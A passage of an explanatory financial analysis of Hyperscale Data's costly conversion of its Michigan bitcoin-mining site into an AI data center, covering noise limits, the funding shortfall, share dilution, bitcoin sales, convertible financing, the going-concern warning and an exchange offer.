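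**Total = L + 10 × log₁₀(n)**

Ten fans at 45 decibels each would together reach 55, the city's limit at night, and twenty would reach 58. Alliance can choose quieter fans, move them away from the houses or put up barriers. These changes would be easier before the coolers are installed than after a failed noise test. Residents say the old fans were worst in hot weather, which is also when the new ones would work hardest.

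Staying under 55 decibels might not settle the residents' lawsuit. In *Valenzuela et al v. Alliance Cloud Services, LLC*, they accuse Alliance of nuisance and negligence. Their lawyer, Laura Sheets, told WXYZ that in most states a company can be liable for substantially interfering with people's use of their homes even if it obeys the local noise code. Alliance could therefore build a hall that satisfies the customer and the city but still have to make it quieter.

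## Can the company pay for the conversion?

Hyperscale Data did not have enough money in November 2026 to finish the conversion. It could probably pay for the first 10 MW, but it still had to raise money for the second. It had already sold its whole bitcoin reserve and suspended its sales of new shares, which it had expected to be the main source of funding.

### The budget and what is left to pay

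In late June, the company planned to set aside about $120 million for the Michigan site. In August, it expected to need more than $100 million, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The company's quarterly report for the period to 30 September (accession number 0001214659-26-014565) gives a cost of $122.1 million for the 20 MW, or about $6.1 million per MW. The estimate has hardly changed since June, even though the work is late.

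CoinLab reports that the company had paid $47.3 million of this by 31 October and expects to pay the other $74.8 million by the end of March 2027, or about $15 million a month. It paid at most about $11 million a month between signing the contract and the end of October, so its monthly payments are set to rise as its reserves shrink.

The $47.3 million is less than the $70 million-plus that the company said in September it had invested, probably because the September total also covers older work on the site, and perhaps the purchase price of the building and the mining equipment. The November figure covers only the infrastructure for the 20 MW. If both are correct, at least $23 million of the September total went to other things. An investor who subtracted $70 million from the budget in September would have expected about $52 million to remain, far less than the company still had to pay six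 weeks later.

If the two halves of the project cost the same, each costs about $61 million, and the company had paid for more than three-quarters of the first half by the end of October. The first half probably costs more than the second because some equipment will serve both, but the company could probably still afford to finish it.

### How large is the gap?

Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it held $50.6 million in bitcoin, cash and restricted cash on 1 November. Cash and restricted cash made up $34.1 million of that, according to Basis Desk. The company sold the bitcoin a week later and also raised $15 million in November through convertible financing, which investors can exchange for shares.

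The table compares this money with the company's likely spending from November to March. The operating costs are an estimate, based on the company's businesses continuing to use cash at the same rate as in the first half of 2026, when they used $9.9 million.

| November 2026 to March 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and restricted cash on 1 November | $34.1 million |
| Last bitcoin sale | $16.0 million |
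| Convertible financing, before fees | $15.0 million |
| **Money available** | **$65.1 million** |
| Remaining conversion cost | $74.8 million |
| Estimated operating costs | $8.3 million |
| **Money needed** | **$83.1 million** |
| **Shortfall** | **$18.0 million** |

The real shortfall could be much larger. Restricted cash is money set aside for a particular purpose, such as a deposit or security for a loan, so it may not be available for construction. The company had only $17.3 million in unrestricted cash at the end of September. If it still had that amount on 1 November, and the rest could not go toward the conversion, the shortfall would be about $35 million. The table also leaves out debt repayments and dividends on preferred stock.

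If the first 10 MW opens in mid-December, it could earn roughly $7 million to $9 million by the end of March, minus any fees the customer has prepaid. The investors in the convertible financing may also provide up to $10 million more if both sides agree and shareholders approve. Together these could nearly close an $18 million gap, if the hall opens on time and no large debts come due.

The company could also delay the second 10 MW until it has rent from the first. That would spread out the bills, but it would postpone half of the rent and might give the customer a reason to terminate.

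### Selling new shares

In June, Hyperscale Data planned to pay for the conversion mainly through an at-the-market offering, a gradual sale of new shares at the current market price. On 18 June, it signed an agreement with the brokerage Spartan Capital Securities to sell up to $300 million of shares. Hyperscale Data decides how many shares to sell and the lowest price it will accept, and either side can suspend the sales, according to the company's filing that day.

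The $300 million was a limit, and Spartan promised only to make reasonable efforts to sell. On 12 October, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it was cutting the limit by $200 million. By the November quarterly report, it had suspended sales.

The company argued in June that these sales had a "relatively low cost of capital" compared with its other options and, unlike some of them, would not add to its debt. New shares carry no interest and never have to be repaid. The cost falls on existing shareholders, because each new share reduces the part of the company they own. This is called dilution, and it gets worse as the price falls:

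**New shares = money raised / share price**

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and an investor owns one million of them. The company then raises $10 million three times while its share price drops:

| Sale | Share price | New shares | Total shares | Investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | – | – | 100 million | 1.00% |
| First $10 million | $1.00 | 10 million | 110 million | 0.91% |
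| Second $10 million | $0.50 | 20 million | 130 million | 0.77% |
| Third $10 million | $0.20 | 50 million | 180 million | 0.56% |

If the price had stayed at $1.00, the investor would still own 0.77% after all three sales. The company also has $30 million more to invest, so a smaller stake is not always a loss. The investor loses if the company sells shares for less than they are worth or spends the money badly.

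Hyperscale Data's share price jumped in June on news of the AI deal, but the gain did not last. In August, the company merged every five shares into one, a reverse split that should have raised the price about fivefold without changing the value of anyone's holding. Yet on 2 September, the day the company announced the end of mining in Michigan, the shares closed at a record low of $0.1984. At that price, the company would have to sell about 377 million new shares to raise the $74.8 million it still needs.

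The share price may have fallen because investors expected the company to pay for the conversion by issuing many new shares, even if they liked the AI contract. The price of bitcoin is an unlikely cause, as it had just risen sharply.

Horne has responded that the company trades at a discount to its peers. He may be right, but one would expect a discount for a company with an unnamed tenant and an unfinished building it cannot yet pay for. If the shares are worth much more than their market price, as his argument implies, the company gives away part of that value each time it sells one.

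### Selling the bitcoin

In June, the company had $94.8 million in cash, restricted cash, bitcoin and silver. In late July, it started selling the bitcoin to help pay for the Michigan site, beginning with about 100 coins. The company did not give the price, but The Block's *Hyperscale Data sells 100 bitcoin to fund Michigan AI data center build* (2026) estimates the coins were worth about $6.5 million.

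The company also opened a credit line that lets it raise cash by pledging bitcoin as security instead of selling it. If bitcoin falls, the lender can ask for more coins or sell those it holds. For example, a $5 million loan against $10 million of bitcoin equals 50% of the coins' value, but 71% if the price drops by 30%. The company has sold its reserve and can pledge only newly mined coins, so the credit line is unlikely to provide much more money.

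The largest sale came in August, when the company sold about 685 bitcoin for $43 million. The Block's *Hyperscale Data sells 685 bitcoin for $43 million* (2026) reports that most of the money was meant for the Michigan data center. In the same announcement, Hyperscale Data (2026) said it had cut its debt by about $30 million. If it used the bitcoin money for that, only about $13 million was left for construction.

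In August, executive chairman Ault still expected bitcoin to remain an important part of the company's strategy and hoped to rebuild the reserve over time. By 8 November, the company had sold its last 211.56 coins for about $16 million, bringing total sales since late July to about 1,113 coins and $74.4 million, according to Basis Desk's *Hyperscale Data Sells Remaining Bitcoin for $16M* (2026). Any bitcoin it holds in future will come mainly from its Montana mine.

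According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), Horne called the sale the company's fastest path to profitability and said it also reduced the risk from changes in bitcoin's price. The average sale price was about $66,800. The 685 coins sold in August would have brought in about $10.6 million more at the price on 1 November. But the company sold its last coins before the price fell in November. If it had kept all 1,113 until 30 November, they would have been worth about $65 million, or $9 million less than it received.

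The $74.4 million from bitcoin cannot cover the $74.8 million left to pay on the conversion. The company had received all but the last $16 million of it before 1 November, so whatever remained of that money is already in its cash balance for that date.

Other miners have also sold their coins to pay for AI sites. The Block reports that Core Scientific sold about 1,900 bitcoin for $175 million in January and planned to sell nearly all the rest during 2026. It received about $92,000 per coin, much more than Hyperscale Data got by waiting until summer to sell.

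### The convertible financing

The company raised the $15 million in two parts, on 6 and 18 November. Investors usually accept a lower interest rate or dividend on convertible financing because they can profit if the share price rises. Convertible financing can dilute existing shareholders as much as an ordinary share sale, but later.

Dilution depends on the conversion price. At a fixed price of $0.30, for example, $15 million would convert into 50 million shares. Some convertible deals instead set the price at a discount to the market on the day of conversion. If the shares had fallen to $0.15 by then, the investors would get at least 100 million. They might then sell those shares, push the price lower and get even more for the next part they convert.

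Hyperscale Data has used convertible debt before. Quartr lists several earlier filings that registered up to 43 million shares for resale by investors who had converted their notes.

### What the going-concern doubt means

In its November quarterly report, the company disclosed substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern. US accounting rules require this disclosure when a company will probably be unable to pay what it owes in the year after it issues its accounts. Management can count on a plan to raise money only if the plan is likely to go ahead and to work. A loan that no lender has agreed to usually fails this test, as does a share sale that depends on the market.

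The warning means that the company needs money it has not yet secured. It does not mean that the company is bankrupt, has missed a payment or will stop work in Dowagiac, and CoinLab makes a similar point. If the company signs a large enough loan, its next accounts could omit the warning.

The company has recovered from such a warning before. New capital and the conversion of debt into shares removed an earlier doubt in 2025, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). This precedent is more reassuring for the customer than for shareholders, whose holdings were diluted. The parent also survived the bankruptcy or liquidation of several subsidiaries, and the customer's contract is with a subsidiary too.

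The company had already reported in August, before the November warning, that its existing money would not last twelve months and that it needed substantial new financing. It then began spending heavily on the conversion, and in September it gave up the income from mining in Michigan.

Its other businesses do not bring in enough cash to fill the gap. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced on 19 November that third-quarter revenue rose 84% to $44.8 million, but revenue had also grown quickly in the first half of the year, when the company lost $54.1 million. Its operations used much less cash than it lost, partly because a fall in the value of its bitcoin counted as a loss without using any cash. Investments used another $45.1 million. The company covered all of this with $70.8 million from share sales, loans and other financing, so it depended on outside money before most of the conversion bills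 arrived.

A going-concern warning can also make the problem worse. Equipment suppliers may ask for payment in advance, and lenders may charge more. The customer may hesitate to install expensive computers in a building whose owner could run out of money.

### Borrowing against the data center

A long-term loan would be the most natural way to pay for the rest of the work. The real estate firm Newmark has been looking for one since October. Hyperscale Data called the planned loan "non-dilutive", because a lender would not receive shares.

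The rent should cover a loan of this size. At 12% interest, repaying $75 million over ten years would cost about $13 million a year. Based on the company's revenue estimate, the first 10 MW would bring in about $22 million to $30 million a year. Even if electricity took about $5 million of that, the rest would be enough to repay the loan, though the lower estimate would leave little to spare after Alliance's other running costs. With the full 20 MW open, the loan would be easy to repay as long as the customer paid.

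Alliance needs the money before it has much rent to show a lender, and the customer has no publicly known credit rating or guarantor. A lender might therefore wait until the first 10 MW is open and the customer has started paying. If the December opening slips by several months, the company may have to pay for more of the work before it can borrow.

Newmark is also looking for financing at a bad time. Companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One weak month could reflect the timing of a few large deals, but a data center executive told the Financial Times in October that financing had become much harder. In early November, Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reported doubts that the world had enough capital for all the planned AI spending. Hyperscale Data needs a tiny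 part of that capital, but it has to compete with larger borrowers whose tenants are safer.

### Is the site worth $750 million?

The company could also sell the site or bring in a partner. If investors accepted the company's minimum price of $750 million for the site, selling a 10% stake would raise $75 million, almost exactly what the company still needs to spend on the conversion.

The AI contract alone does not justify the $750 million minimum price. Discounted at 10% a year, the fees for the initial term are worth about $369 million before costs, or about $511 million if the customer also takes both extensions. A buyer would have to find the rest of the value in the building, the land and the chance of getting more power. The site has about 30 MW today, so the price is $25 million per MW, roughly four times what the company is spending per MW on the conversion. If the site reached the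 340 MW the company hopes for, the price would be only $2.2 million per MW. The minimum therefore makes sense mainly for a buyer who expects the site to get the extra power.

Management's belief that the site could be worth $1.25 billion or more is harder to support, because $1.25 billion is more than all the revenue the company expects from the first 20 MW over twenty years.

Hyperscale Data set the minimum two months before it disclosed the going-concern doubt. It needs money by spring, so it may have to lower the minimum or give a partner better terms. The planned separation from its other businesses in 2027 would bring in no cash, because the company intends to give investors shares in those businesses in exchange for a class of its preferred stock.

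### Why offer to take shares back?

On 20 November, shortly after the going-concern warning, Hyperscale Data (2026) offered to buy back up to 192,308,000 of its ordinary shares for cash and new preferred stock with a 12% dividend. The company valued the offer at $50 million, or $0.26 a share.

Hyperscale Data has since raised the offer to $0.34 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperscale Data Raises Exchange-Offer Consideration to $0.34 Per Common Share* (2026). For every 100 shares, an investor would receive $2 in cash and one preferred share with a liquidation preference of $32. That is the amount the preferred share's holder should receive before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is wound up. The offer runs until the end of 18 December.

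Most of the $0.34 is therefore not cash, and the preferred stock may be worth less than $32. It would pay $3.84 a year, so investors who wanted a 20% return because of the company's finances would pay only about $19 for it. The whole offer would then be worth about $0.21 a share. The stock is also perpetual, so the company never has to buy it back.

The exchange would partly reverse the dilution from earlier share sales and might support the share price, but it would bring in no money for the conversion. If the maximum number of shares hasn't changed and investors offer all of them, the company would pay about $3.8 million in cash right away and owe about $7.4 million a year in dividends. It can usually postpone dividends on this kind of stock, but the unpaid amounts accumulate.

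The offer may also explain why the company stopped selling shares in the market, since US rules restrict companies from buying back their shares while selling new ones. If so, the company could resume selling new ordinary shares after the exchange ends, possibly for less than the $0.34 it offered for each one in the exchange.
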